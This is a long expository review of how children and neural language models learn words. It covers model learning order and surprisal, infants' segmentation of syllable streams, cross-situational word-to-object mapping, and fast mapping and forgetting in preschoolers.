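Chang and Bergen measured surprisal only in places where the word really occurs. A model that gave "ball" a high probability everywhere would do well on this measure, although it would also expect "ball" at the end of "She drank a glass of". *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* therefore also tests places where the word does not occur. It combines three sets of contexts (where the word occurs, where it does not, and both) with three ways of assessing the model:

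- One averages the word's surprisal over contexts from real text.
- Another does the same but weights contexts by how likely the model itself considers them.
- The last measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The study uses nine measures. Some neither rise nor fall steadily during training, so a halfway cutoff makes no sense for them. The study instead counts a word as learned when its measure stops changing much.

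None of the nine produced a learning order like children's. The strongest correlation with children's ages of acquisition was 0.31, and many were close to zero or negative. Frequency explained 61% of the variation when the measure was surprisal in contexts where the word occurs, but only 6% when it was surprisal in contexts where the word does not occur. The 6% figure is weak evidence about how models learn, because all the predictors together explained only 8% of the variation on that measure, which may be mostly noise.

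Most of the measures showed models learning abstract words earlier than concrete ones, and shorter words earlier than longer ones. Both results differ from those of Chang and Bergen, probably because the methods differ. Abstract words and short words tend to be frequent, and Chang and Bergen held frequency constant, whereas these results appear to describe each property by itself.

Models trained only on adults' speech to children (29 million words and word pieces from CHILDES) matched the order in which children learn words no better than models trained on larger and more varied text. This suggests that the gap between models and children does not come only from training on books and encyclopedias. However, the CHILDES models also had less text to learn from, and they may have learned too poorly for their order to mean much.

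### Predicting children's vocabulary from models

A model that learns words in a different order from children could still help to predict when children learn them. If words are easier to learn when their contexts make them predictable, a trained model's surprisal should be related to children's ages of acquisition. *Predicting Age of Acquisition for Children's Early Vocabulary in Five Languages* (2023) reports this relationship for verbs, adjectives and function words, but not for nouns. With frequency and concreteness held constant, children said these words earlier if they were more predictable in child-directed speech. Children also said the same verb or adjective earlier in languages where it was more predictable.

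Findings about a model's surprisal at the end of training need not hold for the order in which it learned words. Chang and Bergen found correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between the lowest surprisal a model reached for a word and the word's age of acquisition in that model. With frequency held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

Three studies from 2026 found that language models provided little or no information beyond word frequency. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of home video from 20 English-speaking families, with about 1,000 to 725,000 words and word pieces per family. They predicted the ages at which children learned CDI words with a regression on log frequency, concreteness and word class, then replaced log frequency with surprisal from one of three sources: the average of the single-family models, a model trained on all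 the families together, or models trained on CHILDES. Surprisal was somewhat related to children's learning, but it did not predict that learning better than frequency did, whichever source it came from. Feng and colleagues suggest that surprisal partly repeats the information in frequency and adds noise.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* tested whether the order in which models learn words improves predictions based on frequency, concreteness and word class. The study used the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls when predictions improve but rises with every extra predictor. A useful addition had to lower the score by more than 2, a threshold set in advance, but adding the models' learning order raised it by 0.66. Models trained on a child's own input had a small advantage, which reversed once the analysis took frequency into account.

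*From Exposure to Expectation* used three language models to measure the surprisal, or unpredictability, of 225 Spanish nouns, both in a fixed sentence ("mom picked up the ...") and in real utterances to children. All six sets of surprisals correlated weakly and positively with age of acquisition (0.14 to 0.31), so children tended to learn less predictable nouns later. Frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation in age of acquisition, and surprisal added at most 1.1 percentage points. Some theories hold that learners gain most from what they fail to predict, which suggests that children should learn words faster from less predictable contexts. The study found no reliable evidence of this.

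The model may have been a poor model of Spanish, so the study also tested it against eye-tracking records of 45 Chilean adults reading short passages. Readers spent longer on words to which one of the three models gave a higher surprisal, even after accounting for word frequency and length. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model was given only the previous three words. The model's estimates therefore reflect something about how adults process Spanish. A direct comparison of surprisal's effects on reading and learning gave different results depending on the surprisal measure, so the study does not show that surprisal matters more for reading.

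None of the 2026 results contradicts the finding about verbs, adjectives and function words. The Spanish study covered only nouns, the one class in which the earlier study also found no effect. *Baby Scale* replaced frequency with surprisal and did not test what surprisal adds to frequency. The study of learning order did not use surprisal at the end of training. The evidence fits a limited role for predictability, mainly for words whose meaning depends on the words around them. For nouns, which make up half of the toddler checklist, a model's estimates could add little to what frequency already predicts.

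### Saying a word and predicting it

Comparisons of word learning in models and children measure different abilities. A child who says "ball" has to remember the word, connect it with balls, want to mention one and produce the sounds, while a model only has to give "ball" enough probability to reach a cutoff in places where a writer used it. Children also go through stages in which they say only one or two words at a time, which favors words like "hi" and "uh" that make sense alone. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* notes that parents' reports of what a child says reflect the child's general ability to speak as well as vocabulary size.

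Braginsky and colleagues found that the number of sounds in a word matters mainly for saying it, so comparing models with reports of what children understand, rather than what they say, would probably shrink the difference in the effect of word length. It would not remove the difference in the effect of concreteness, because children also understand concrete words earlier. Frequency would probably look a little more important, since reports of what children say also depend on which sounds they can make.

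Another difference is that the cutoff depends on how well the model eventually predicts each word, while the measure for children ignores how well they use a word. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a similar cutoff for models that learn from pictures as well as text. In one setup, the average surprisal at the end of training was above 8 bits for verbs, compared with 1.6 bits for nouns in familiar combinations with verbs and 4.8 bits for nouns in new ones. Although the models could predict nouns far better, they reached the cutoff for both at nearly the same time, after about 450 steps for nouns and about 500 for verbs.

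The measures therefore account for some of the gap, but a model trained only on text also lacks information that children have. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of giving models some of this information. Each training example had a picture of a scene before an action, a short sentence describing the action and a picture of the scene afterward. They trained one model only to predict the sentence from the two pictures. Others spent half their training on this and half on predicting one picture from the other picture and the sentence.

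In the best of these mixed setups, models reached the cutoff for verbs in about a quarter to a third fewer steps, and for nouns in only 5 to 13% fewer. The gain was mostly for verbs that name a result, such as "open" or "slice", and almost absent for verbs that name a manner of acting, such as "pet" or "lick". Before-and-after pictures show that a banana has been sliced, but they hardly show how a hand moved. Ma and colleagues do not claim that children learn this way, but their experiment shows that a model can learn words in a different order without any change in word frequency if it has something besides text to learn from.

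## Learning from co-occurrence: finding words in speech and matching them to things

The language models described so far learned from text with spaces between the words. Infants learn from speech, which has no reliable pauses between words, so they have to find "ball" in a stream of sound before they can work out which of the things around them it refers to. A learner can find words by tracking which syllables occur together, and can learn what a word refers to by tracking which objects are present when people say it. Psychologists call both statistical learning, which means learning from how often elements occur and occur together.

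### Finding words in a stream of syllables

In the phrase "pretty baby", the syllable "ty" follows "pre" more reliably than "ba" follows "ty", because many different words can come after "pretty". A drop in transitional probability is therefore a clue that one word has ended and another has begun. The clue is enough to find the words in this stream:

> bidakupadotibidakugolabupadotigolabubidaku

"Bi" occurs three times and "da" follows it every time, so the transitional probability from "bi" to "da" is 1. The probability from "da" to "ku" is also 1. "Ku" occurs three times too, but the last time is at the end of the stream. "Pa" follows it once and "go" follows it once, so each has a probability of 1/2. Of the remaining pairs, "pa-do", "do-ti", "go-la" and "la-bu" have a probability of 1, and the others have a probability of 1/2. Cutting the stream wherever the probability drops to 1/2 gives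 three words, "bidaku", "padoti" and "golabu".

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, played 24 infants a two-minute stream of synthesized speech. It contained four made-up words, each repeated 45 times in random order but never twice in a row. The speech was monotone and had no pauses or stress, so the transitional probabilities between syllables were the only clue to where words began. These were 1 within words and 1/3 across word boundaries, because any of the other three words could come next.

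The researchers then measured how long the infants listened to different strings of three syllables. A light blinked to one side of the infant, and a string repeated until the infant looked away. On average, infants listened for 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders they had never heard. Infants who have become very familiar with something tend to prefer what is new, so their longer listening to the new orders suggests that they recognized the words.

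Another 24 infants took a harder test. Their stream included the words "daropi" and "golatu", and one of the test strings was "pigola", which they had heard whenever "golatu" came straight after "daropi". On average, infants listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to such "part-words" for 7.60 seconds. Each test string was a word for half the infants and a part-word for the other half, so a preference for certain sounds cannot explain the difference. This small average gap is evidence that the group had learned something, but it doesn't show how well any one infant knew the words.

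The infants might also have been responding to token frequency, since each word occurred 45 times and each part-word only about 15. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, removed this difference by making two of the four words twice as common as the other two. If each common word occurs 90 times and is followed by the other common word half the time, the part-word that straddles them occurs 45 times, as often as a rare word. But the transitional probability at the boundary inside that part-word is 1/2, compared with 1 between syllables within a word. Eight-month-olds still distinguished words from part-words, so they were not relying only on how often they heard each string.

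Learners can also use the relative frequency of syllable pairs, as Aslin and Saffran (2025) note in *Statistical learning*. In *Infants Generalize Representations of Statistically Segmented Words*, 17-month-olds learned to link objects both with words from a speech stream and with part-words that had occurred often in it. A string that is common enough can apparently serve as a name even when its transitional probabilities indicate that it spans two words.

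Bates and Elman connected the 1996 experiment to neural networks in a commentary in the same issue of *Science*. Networks could already learn linguistic regularities from large, imperfect samples of language, but skeptics had argued that infants lack the memory and attention to learn this way. Bates and Elman thought this conclusion was premature, since the infants in the experiment had learned from two minutes of speech.

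### From synthetic streams to natural speech

Every word in these streams had three syllables, but every word in the 24-word sample of talk about a ball has one, so no transition falls inside a word. Both transitions in "you kicked the" have a probability of 1, and a learner who relied on transitional probabilities alone would take the phrase for a single word. More input would help, because "you" and "kicked" would appear next to other words, but the learner would probably still mistake very common phrases for single words.

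Words are also harder to segment when they vary in length. Johnson and Tyler found that infants could segment streams of equally long words but failed when the lengths varied. Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*, cite this work among the evidence that statistical learning is more limited than researchers once believed. Natural speech may partly make up for the difficulty of varied lengths. *Statistical Learning Across Development* describes an experiment in which seven-month-olds did segment words of varying length, but only when the speaker used the exaggerated melody of speech to infants.

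Nobody has claimed that infants rely on transitional probabilities alone. Most English words are stressed on the first syllable, which is a useful clue to where words begin. Other languages have different stress patterns, so infants must learn this one, and to do that they need to know some words already. Infants could use transitional probabilities to find their first few words, learn the stress pattern from those, and then use it to find more.

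By 11 months, infants can also recognize a word from the stream in a different voice, as they would need to in real life. But Aslin and Saffran urge researchers to move beyond syllable triplets, because infants outside the laboratory face several learning problems at once. The experiments are good evidence that infants can use transitional probabilities, but weaker evidence about how many real words they find that way.

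### Matching words to things across scenes

An infant who can pick out the word "cup" in speech still has to learn what it refers to. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a stranger who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit appears in a field. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or the grass, and the stranger cannot tell which from a single scene. Comparing several scenes in which the word is used may be enough to identify its meaning, a process researchers call cross-situational learning.

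Suppose a child hears "cup" in three scenes, each with three things in view:

| Object | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Spoon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After the first scene, the cup, the spoon and the dog are equally likely. After the second, the cup and the spoon are tied, and after the third, only the cup has been present every time.

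A learner could match a word to an object by counting how often each object is present when the word is heard, or by ruling out any object that is missing. Ruling out is faster but more easily upset. If the cup is the only candidate left and a parent asks "Where's your cup?" with no cup in view, ruling out leaves no candidates, while the cup's count would still be at least as high as any other. Smith, Smith and Blythe (2011), in *Cross-Situational Learning*, found that adults rule out candidates quite strictly when there are few of them. When there are many, or when other words come in between, adults do something closer to counting.

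Yu and Smith (2007) tested how much adults can learn in this way in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*. They taught 38 students 18 made-up words for unusual objects. Each trial presented two, three or four words with the same number of pictures, and nothing indicated which word went with which picture. Each word appeared six times, and training took under six minutes per condition. The students then chose the picture for each word from four options, so guessing would have given 4.5 correct answers out of 18 on average.

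With two words and two pictures per trial, students learned more than 16 of the 18 pairs. With three of each they learned more than 13, and with four of each almost 10. Many had insisted before the test that they knew none of the pairs.

In a follow-up experiment with four words and four pictures per trial, more repetition hardly helped. Students learning nine words got 5.1 right after eight exposures to each word and 5.5 after twelve. Students learning 18 words got 9.5 right after only six exposures, about the same proportion. With nine words, a given wrong picture appears on an average of 3 out of every 8 trials that include a word, however often the word is repeated. With 18 words, it appears on only 3 out of every 17, so the right picture stands out more. Yu and Smith suggest that this is why a larger vocabulary is not harder to learn, even with fewer exposures per word.

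Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, ran a simpler version with 55 infants aged 12 and 14 months. The infants saw 30 slides in less than four minutes, each with two colored shapes and two words, and each of the six word-shape pairs appeared ten times. When the infants were then tested with one word and two shapes, 46 of the 55 looked longer on average at the right shape. The test was modest, because the infants only had to prefer the right shape to one other, immediately after training. A later experiment by the same researchers found no learning in the group as a whole, so learning at this age seems to depend on the details of the task.

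### The same count at different intervals

In a child's life, repetitions of a word with its object are usually much further apart than in a four-minute session. Vlach and Johnson (2013), in *Memory constraints on infants' cross-situational statistical learning*, varied the timing of exposures and kept their number the same. They showed 12 word-object pairs, six times each, to 16 infants aged 16 months and 16 aged 20 months. Half the pairs were massed, with the same object on six slides in a row, and half were interleaved, with 26 seconds between appearances.

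The 20-month-olds learned both kinds of pair. The 16-month-olds learned the massed pairs but performed at chance on the interleaved ones, although they looked at the slides for about as long as the older infants. Success on interleaved pairs was related to age but not to vocabulary size, so Vlach and Johnson attribute the difference to the development of memory. With only 16 infants per group, the age at which infants begin to learn interleaved pairs is uncertain.

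Schwartz and Terrell found the opposite, that toddlers learned more from presentations spread over time. The two results may be compatible. Vlach and Johnson explain that spacing helps when learners can still recall the earlier occasion, because the effort of recalling it strengthens the memory. If they have forgotten it, they cannot combine the two occasions. Forgetting does more harm when each scene is ambiguous, because learners can then identify the word's referent only by comparing scenes. A count of co-occurrences therefore overstates the evidence available to a young infant who has forgotten most of them.

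### Propose but verify

Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, argue that a learner makes one guess about a word's meaning and remembers only that guess. The learner keeps the guess if it fits the next scene and otherwise replaces it with a new one. This process, which they later named "propose but verify", would take less memory than keeping totals for every word and every object.

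In one study of how ambiguous real scenes are, adults watched 40-second videos of parents talking to infants aged 12 to 15 months. The videos were silent except for a beep wherever the parent had said a particular common word, which the viewers had to guess. At least half the viewers guessed correctly for only 7% of the videos, and in all of those the word was a noun for a whole object, such as "bag" or "horse". For 90% of the videos, fewer than a third of viewers guessed correctly.

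In another experiment, a made-up word replaced the beep, so that viewers could combine information from five videos of the same word. For some viewers, one of the five was highly informative, and the researchers varied its position. Viewers who saw the informative video first did much better at the end than those who saw it third or last. The position would not have mattered by the end if viewers had been totaling up the evidence. Viewers who saw only uninformative videos did not improve.

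A wrong guess also hindered later learning. When the informative video came last, 22% of viewers guessed correctly from it, compared with 47% when it came one to three days after the earlier videos. Medina and colleagues suggest that viewers had forgotten their wrong guesses and could start again.

The researchers also object that learners who look for what all scenes have in common can arrive at meanings that are too vague. Nearly every scene contains some "thing" and somebody "looking", so a learner who compared enough varied scenes might settle on one of those meanings. Gleitman and Trueswell (2018), in *Easy Words*, add that accumulating observations would hinder learning if learners had to remember them all.

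Final test scores cannot distinguish the two accounts, because a learner who keeps a single guess also tends to end up with the right answer, since the next scene usually rules out a wrong guess but not a correct one. Learners' choices right after a wrong guess can distinguish them. Suppose a learner guesses in the first scene above that "cup" means the dog, and the second scene has a cup, a spoon and a ball. A learner who kept totals would know that the ball is new and avoid it, while a learner who remembered only "dog" would choose the ball a third of the time.

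In *Propose but verify*, Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) used this test to teach 15 students 12 words. Each trial paired one word with five pictures, and the students clicked on their guess. Their accuracy rose over the five trials for each word. But after a wrong guess, they chose the right picture on the next trial only about 20% of the time, which is chance, even though it had been on the screen both times. Their eye movements did not favor it either. Further experiments, including some trials with only two pictures, led the researchers to the same conclusion.

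This account also predicts frequency effects. If 7% of a word's uses are informative, and learners forget their wrong guesses between uses, the chance that a learner has met at least one informative use is 52% after ten uses and 97% after fifty. Learners would then acquire frequent words earlier without tracking their frequency, so the link between frequency and age of acquisition does not favor gradual learning over single guesses.

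### Evidence for more than one candidate

Defenders of gradual learning reply that learners whose choices are no better than chance can still know something. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023), in *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, describe an experiment in which adults were trained again on words they had failed to learn. They learned these words better than new ones, so they must have kept some partial knowledge. In another experiment, adults clicked on the right object but also glanced at objects that had often accompanied the word. A learner who had stored a single meaning would have no reason to look at them.

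The importance of the first guess also varies. In one experiment that Roembke and colleagues review, four-year-olds learned best when their initial pairings were mostly right, but young adults learned best when they started with wrong ones. *Cross-Situational Statistical Learning of New Words Despite Bilateral Hippocampal Damage* reports that adults with severe amnesia can also learn words across scenes, though more slowly. This is hard to explain if learning depends entirely on consciously remembering a guess.

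Many researchers now combine the two accounts. Yurovsky and Frank propose that learners remember one favored meaning well and the alternatives less well, with memory for the alternatives getting worse when there are more of them or when more time passes. This would explain why Trueswell and colleagues found no evidence that learners remembered the alternatives when five pictures were on the screen, while other experiments did. Roembke and colleagues also favor a mixed account, in which associations build up gradually while explicit guesses and attention influence which ones grow stronger.

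The evidence from children is less clear. Results in Wang, Luo and Li's *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning* support the propose-but-verify account when the referent is clear. Roembke and colleagues cite other evidence that young children keep only one candidate meaning for a word, but they also cite a proposal that young children rely more than adults on gradual, unconscious learning. Few experiments have tested whether children still know the words after a delay.

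As of 2025, the dispute continues, but over narrower questions. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* still describes gradual association as controversial, and studies how learners who store several meanings would get rid of the wrong ones. *Seeking Meaning* examines whether laboratory findings on cross-situational learning apply to the real world, where scenes are far more cluttered and words occur in sentences.

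## What children learn about a word from one exposure

A child who learns words by comparing scenes needs several scenes, but the preschooler who says "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo has learned something from one. How much the child has learned depends on what counts as learning the word, which can mean at least four things:

1. The child chooses the right referent, looking at the ibex when a parent says "ibex".
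2. The child remembers the word form and can recognize or say "ibex" later, whatever it seems to mean.
3. The child retains the link between the word and the animal, and can find the ibex in a picture book the next day.
4. The child has the adult meaning, and uses "ibex" for ibexes but not for other wild goats.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A child who picks out the ibex only because the other animals are a lion and a zebra may not know an hour later which animal was the ibex. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, used "fast mapping" for the quick, partial learning after one or a few exposures and "extended mapping" for the slow process that turns it into the adult meaning.

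### How one use can narrow down a meaning

Swingley (2010) notes in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning* that young children's guesses about a new word are often surprisingly accurate, both about what the speaker means at that moment and about the whole category the word names. Grammar is one clue they use. Carey (2010), in *Beyond Fast Mapping*, describes a 1957 experiment by the psychologist Roger Brown in which children saw someone use an unfamiliar tool to perform an unfamiliar action on an unfamiliar substance. Children who heard "this is a seb" took "seb" to mean the tool, those who heard "this is some seb" took it to mean the substance, and those who heard "this is sebbing" took it to mean the action.

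In a later experiment, children who heard a doll called "a dax" extended the word to similar dolls, while children who heard it called "Dax" treated the word as that doll's own name. They did not treat "Dax" as a box's own name when the word was used for a box with ribbons. So the children used both grammar and their existing beliefs about which things have names of their own.

Children can also work out a new word by elimination. A child who knows "cup" and "ball" and sees a cup, a ball and a whisk can infer that "whisk" means the third object. But *The right thing at the right time* (Axelsson, Churchley and Horst, 2012) points out that elimination and memory require attention to different things. The child has to look at the cup and the ball to rule them out, but has to take in something about the whisk to remember the word later, so a child can choose correctly and still remember very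 little.

### The chromium tray

Carey and Bartlett wanted to know how much three-year-olds could learn from a word they heard once, in passing, with no hint that anyone was teaching them. They used "chromium" as a name for olive green. In the middle of some ordinary activity, such as setting up for snacks, a nursery-school teacher took a child aside, pointed out two trays and asked for the chromium one, adding "Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could fetch the right tray by understanding only "not the red one", so doing so was no evidence of having learned the new word. (One exposure here means one occasion. The teacher said the word twice.)

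The main study included nineteen children, with an average age of three and a half. Seven to ten days after the request, a researcher gave them several tests, disguised among games that had nothing to do with color. The children had to find "chromium" among nine colors, name a piece of olive paper, and say whether various words were colors, including "purple", "cold", "chromium" and the made-up word "tearval". Ten weeks after the first request, the teacher used "chromium" on two more occasions, and the researcher repeated the tests about a week later.

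On the test of finding the color, 9 of the 19 children (47%) earned credit after one exposure, and 12 (63%) after the second round. Most of them chose olive, and a few earned credit because their choices fit a consistent confusion of olive with a similar color. But 7 of 20 other children (35%), who had never heard the word, also earned credit, probably because olive looked like the odd one out. If the 19 had guessed in the same way, about seven would have succeeded, so the single exposure may have helped only about two of them. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant after one exposure and was only marginally significant after the second round (p < 0.08).

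The question about "tearval" gives somewhat better evidence, though from even fewer children. Eight children understood that task at the first test. Four of them said that "chromium" was a color and "tearval" was not, and none said the reverse. If those four had been guessing, all of them would have favored "chromium" only one time in 16. At the second test, six children favored "chromium" and none favored "tearval".

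The naming test showed another kind of learning. One child called olive "crum" after the first exposure. Others said "I forgot" or "that's a hard one", which no child in the control groups ever said. These children seem to have learned that olive has its own name without remembering what it was. By the second round, 67% of the children had changed what they called olive, compared with 27% of children who had only named it twice.

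The children's results varied in ways that averages do not show. Across both rounds, eight of the 19 learned nothing that the tests could detect, and two more probably learned nothing. Two knew that olive had its own name but could not produce it. Three knew that "chromium" was a color word, and may have known which color, but kept calling olive by the name they had used before. Two took "chromium" to be another word for green. The other two linked "chromium" to olive and knew that olive had its own name, but only one of them could say the word.

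Children did not always progress steadily. One child who had taken "chromium" to mean green seemed to know the word fully after the first exposure. The child called olive "crum", chose olive when asked for "chromium" and classed the word as a color. By the second round, the child was calling olive "green" again and accepted both "green" and "chromium" as names for it.

Color words may also be an unusually hard test of memory. Holland, Simpson and Riggs (2015), in *Young children retain fast mapped object labels*, taught 354 three- and four-year-olds the word "koba" as a name for an object, color, shape or texture. Between 76% and 90% of the children chose the right referent immediately. Memory was above chance for all four kinds of word after five minutes, but only for object names after a week. Carey and Bartlett tested a color word after a week, so their weak result fits the findings of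 this larger study.

### The slow part of learning a word

Carey later counted 2 of 34 children, across the main study and a pilot study, who learned the full meaning of "chromium" (she counts 20 children in the main study, not the original 19). She considered this slow progress as important as the fast start, which is what later researchers mostly remembered. Children know more than 6,000 words by age six. Unless they can guess every meaning at first hearing, they must be partway through learning hundreds or thousands of words at any time. They need some way to keep an entry for each word in memory while they work out the rest of its meaning.

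Carey came across an early sign that children can learn something about a word from one exposure by accident. In an experiment on the words "more" and "less", she had asked three-year-olds, as a control condition, to make it so that there was "tiv" green water in a container. The children added water. About six weeks later, the same children played a game of opposites, answering "down" when the experimenter said "up", for example. When the experimenter said "tiv", most of the children looked blank, but about a quarter said "more" or "less". These children had apparently learned that "tiv" was a word for an amount, though no one had told them what it meant. The observation is suggestive at best, since Carey gives no figure for children who had never heard "tiv", and some of them might also have answered "more" in a game full of words like "little" and "big".

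### Choosing well and forgetting

Two-year-olds are much better at choosing the referent of a new word than at remembering it. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, tested the same children on both. On each trial, a child saw two familiar objects and an unfamiliar one, and heard a request such as "get the block" or "get the roke". Children chose the right object 73% of the time when it was familiar and 69% when it was unfamiliar; chance was 33%.

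Five minutes later, the researchers showed the children three of the unfamiliar objects they had already seen, two of which had been named for them. The children could no longer succeed by rejecting familiar objects or picking the newest one. They had to remember which name went with which object, and they did no better than chance.

The number of new names does not fully explain the poor retention. Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, report results from a version with only three trials before the delay. Of 20 children, 12 chose the right unfamiliar object, but only three of those 12 found it again after five minutes, fewer than the four expected from guessing.

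When the experimenter responded to a child's choice by lifting the object away from the others, pointing to it and naming it, children remembered the first four names of the session. When the experimenter only named the object while the child was looking at it, they remembered none. Horst and Samuelson attribute the poor memory to familiar objects competing with the new one for attention at the moment of choice, and to the new links between names and objects competing with one another over the session.

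Axelsson and colleagues tested which part of naming an object outright helps children remember the name, using four new names and 48 two-year-olds. After each choice, the experimenter named the correct object for every child. Depending on the child's group, she also lit the object from below, covered the other objects with clear boxes, did both, or only pointed. Five minutes later, children who had seen the object light up remembered 60% of the names, compared with 40% for the other children. Those who had seen only pointing performed at chance, although they had heard each name as often as everyone else. Each group had only 12 children, and a test across all four groups was not statistically significant, but the result is consistent with the idea that remembering a name depends on attention to the object.

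Kucker and Samuelson let some two-year-olds handle unfamiliar objects for a minute or two before asking them to choose which one a new word named. Of the 13 who chose correctly, 10 still remembered the link five minutes later. Other children spent the preparation time hearing the new words instead, by pressing colored shapes on a touch screen. Only 6 of 18 remembered the link, which is exactly chance. Without any preparation, 8 of 18 did, which is not reliably better than chance. Extra hearings of a word form therefore gave no detectable help with linking it to an object, though some children may have linked the words to the colored shapes instead.

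### Why some experiments find lasting memory

Other researchers have reported far better memory. In an experiment Lori Markson and Paul Bloom published in 1997, three- and four-year-olds and adults played a game with four familiar and six unfamiliar objects and heard a sentence like "let's use the koba". A month later they could still pick out the koba. They also remembered which object the experimenter's uncle had given her, so this kind of memory is not special to words. They did not remember which object should have a sticker on it.

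Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds*, tested word learning under much harder conditions. Over ten minutes, 72 children with an average age of 30 months heard six new words once each, among many familiar ones. For each new word, one screen showed a familiar object and another showed a new one, and the child had three seconds from the start of the word to point to the object it meant. At the end, all six newly named objects appeared together, and the child had to find one of them.

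Thirty-nine percent of the children answered correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. If the children who did not remember the word guessed at random, about 27% remembered it. Even children who had pointed to the wrong object, or to nothing, when they first heard the word were right 28% of the time. A study that tests memory only in children who first chose correctly may therefore miss some learning.

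*Fast mapping across time* (Vlach and Sandhofer, 2012) reran the Markson and Bloom game and got the opposite result. Three-year-olds and adults forgot which object was the koba.

| Experiment | Age | New names per child | How the child met the name | Longest delay | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horst and Samuelson | 2 | 8 | Chose the object from three | 5 minutes | At chance, unless the experimenter named the object outright |
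| Spiegel and Halberda | 2 to 3 | 6 | Heard it once, with two objects to choose from | 3.5 minutes | Above chance |
| Markson and Bloom | 3 to 4 | 1 | Heard it during a game | 1 month | Good |
| Vlach and Sandhofer | 3 | 1 | Heard it once during a game | 1 month | Good at once, much worse after a week |
| Holland and colleagues | 3 to 4 | 1 | Chose the object from five | 1 week | Above chance for names of objects only |

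Critics object that an experiment with a single new name does not necessarily test memory for the name, because a child may remember only that one object was special and choose it again. Axelsson and colleagues therefore recommend at least two new names, so that the child has to distinguish them. Markson and Bloom's sticker condition is some evidence against this explanation of their result, because the sticker also singled out one object, and after a month children had forgotten which one. The objection does not apply to Spiegel and Halberda's experiment, since every object in their test had a name.

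Differences in age, delay and sample size probably explain much of the disagreement between Spiegel and Halberda and Horst and Samuelson. Spiegel and Halberda's children were six months older on average and were tested after a delay of 1.25 to 3.5 minutes. Their effect was also small enough for a smaller study to miss. If 27% of children remember a word and the rest guess among three objects, about 51% will be right. In the three-trial version of Horst and Samuelson's task, about six of the 12 children would then choose correctly, compared with four if they all guessed. Three did, but 12 children are too few to rule out a modest amount of memory.

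Experimenters also differ in how much they help children remember, often without meaning to. In one study, every child could still identify a named object after a week, but the experimenter had introduced it by saying how special it was to her. Other experimenters have repeated the name up to nine times, or reminded children of it just before the test. Vlach and Sandhofer suspected that these aids explained the impressive results, and tested the effect of the aids directly.

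### Forgetting curves

In the basic version of the experiment, 54 three-year-olds and 54 students played a game in which they used pennies, string and other familiar objects to measure six unfamiliar ones. At one point the experimenter said "Let's measure the koba." Nobody mentioned the word again until the test, when a different experimenter put all ten objects on a table and asked for the koba. Each participant took the test once, either immediately, a week later or a month later, so no earlier test could remind them of the word.

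Most of the children and nearly all the adults were right when tested immediately, but both groups did much worse after a week or a month. The drop was steep at first and then flattened, as it does for most of what people learn. Three test times are too few to determine the exact shape of the curve, but they are enough to rule out the absence of forgetting that earlier studies had led researchers to expect. Adults forgot too, so the forgetting is not a sign of an immature memory.

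Another 162 three-year-olds received one, two or three kinds of help in remembering. Some heard that the next toy was special, others also heard its name six times, and the rest heard both and were asked to say the name, "koba," themselves. Only the children who received all three kinds of help showed no significant forgetting over the month.

On the immediate test, children who had no help did about as well as children who had all three kinds, and the differences became significant only after a month. An experimenter who tested word learning only at the end of a session, as most have, would conclude that children learn a name as well from hearing it once as from hearing it six times. Because each kind of help was added to the previous one, the experiment does not show what repetition contributes by itself. Even children who heard the name six times and were told that the toy was special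 forgot a good deal.

### What repetition adds to a first exposure

One-exposure learning is evidence against accounts on which children store nothing about a word until they have heard it many times, but it fits accounts on which every hearing strengthens a memory. By the power law of learning, the first hearing should add more than any later one. The experiments mostly show a weak, partial memory that fades within a week unless something renews it, and later exposures can do this.

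Vlach and Sandhofer attribute this renewal to the same process that can make spaced exposures effective, in which recalling an earlier exposure strengthens the memory. Children hear common words again before forgetting them, but gradually forget a word that never recurs. On this view, children do not need to know in advance which words will be useful, because useful words tend to recur.

Some forgetting between exposures may even help children learn a word's meaning. In an earlier experiment by Vlach, Sandhofer and a colleague, children saw several objects with the same new name, either one right after another or 30 seconds apart. Three minutes later, those who had seen them 30 seconds apart were better at applying the name to new examples. Vlach and Sandhofer propose that children see the shared features again with each example but have time to forget accidental ones, such as the color of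 one particular toy. They would then remember roughly the features that matter to the adult meaning.

Repetition does not always teach a child what a word means, however, and Carey gives number words as an example. Two-year-olds learn to recite "one, two, three" while pointing at things, but for a long time they do not know what most of these words mean. They learn "one" first. For another six to eight months, they grab a handful of pennies whether someone asks for two or four. They do know that "two" contrasts with "one", because they never hand over just one penny when asked for two. When asked for "three" fish, they choose a card with three fish over a card with one, but choose at random between three fish and two.

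Children learn number words by a kind of fast mapping followed by a very long extended mapping, and a shortage of exposure is an unlikely cause of the delay. Carey argues that children usually learn a word by testing meanings they can already think of, but that they cannot yet represent exact numbers in the way counting requires. On this account, they have to build a new concept before repetition can attach a word to it. Researchers who think that children have the right concepts from the start would need another explanation for the delay.

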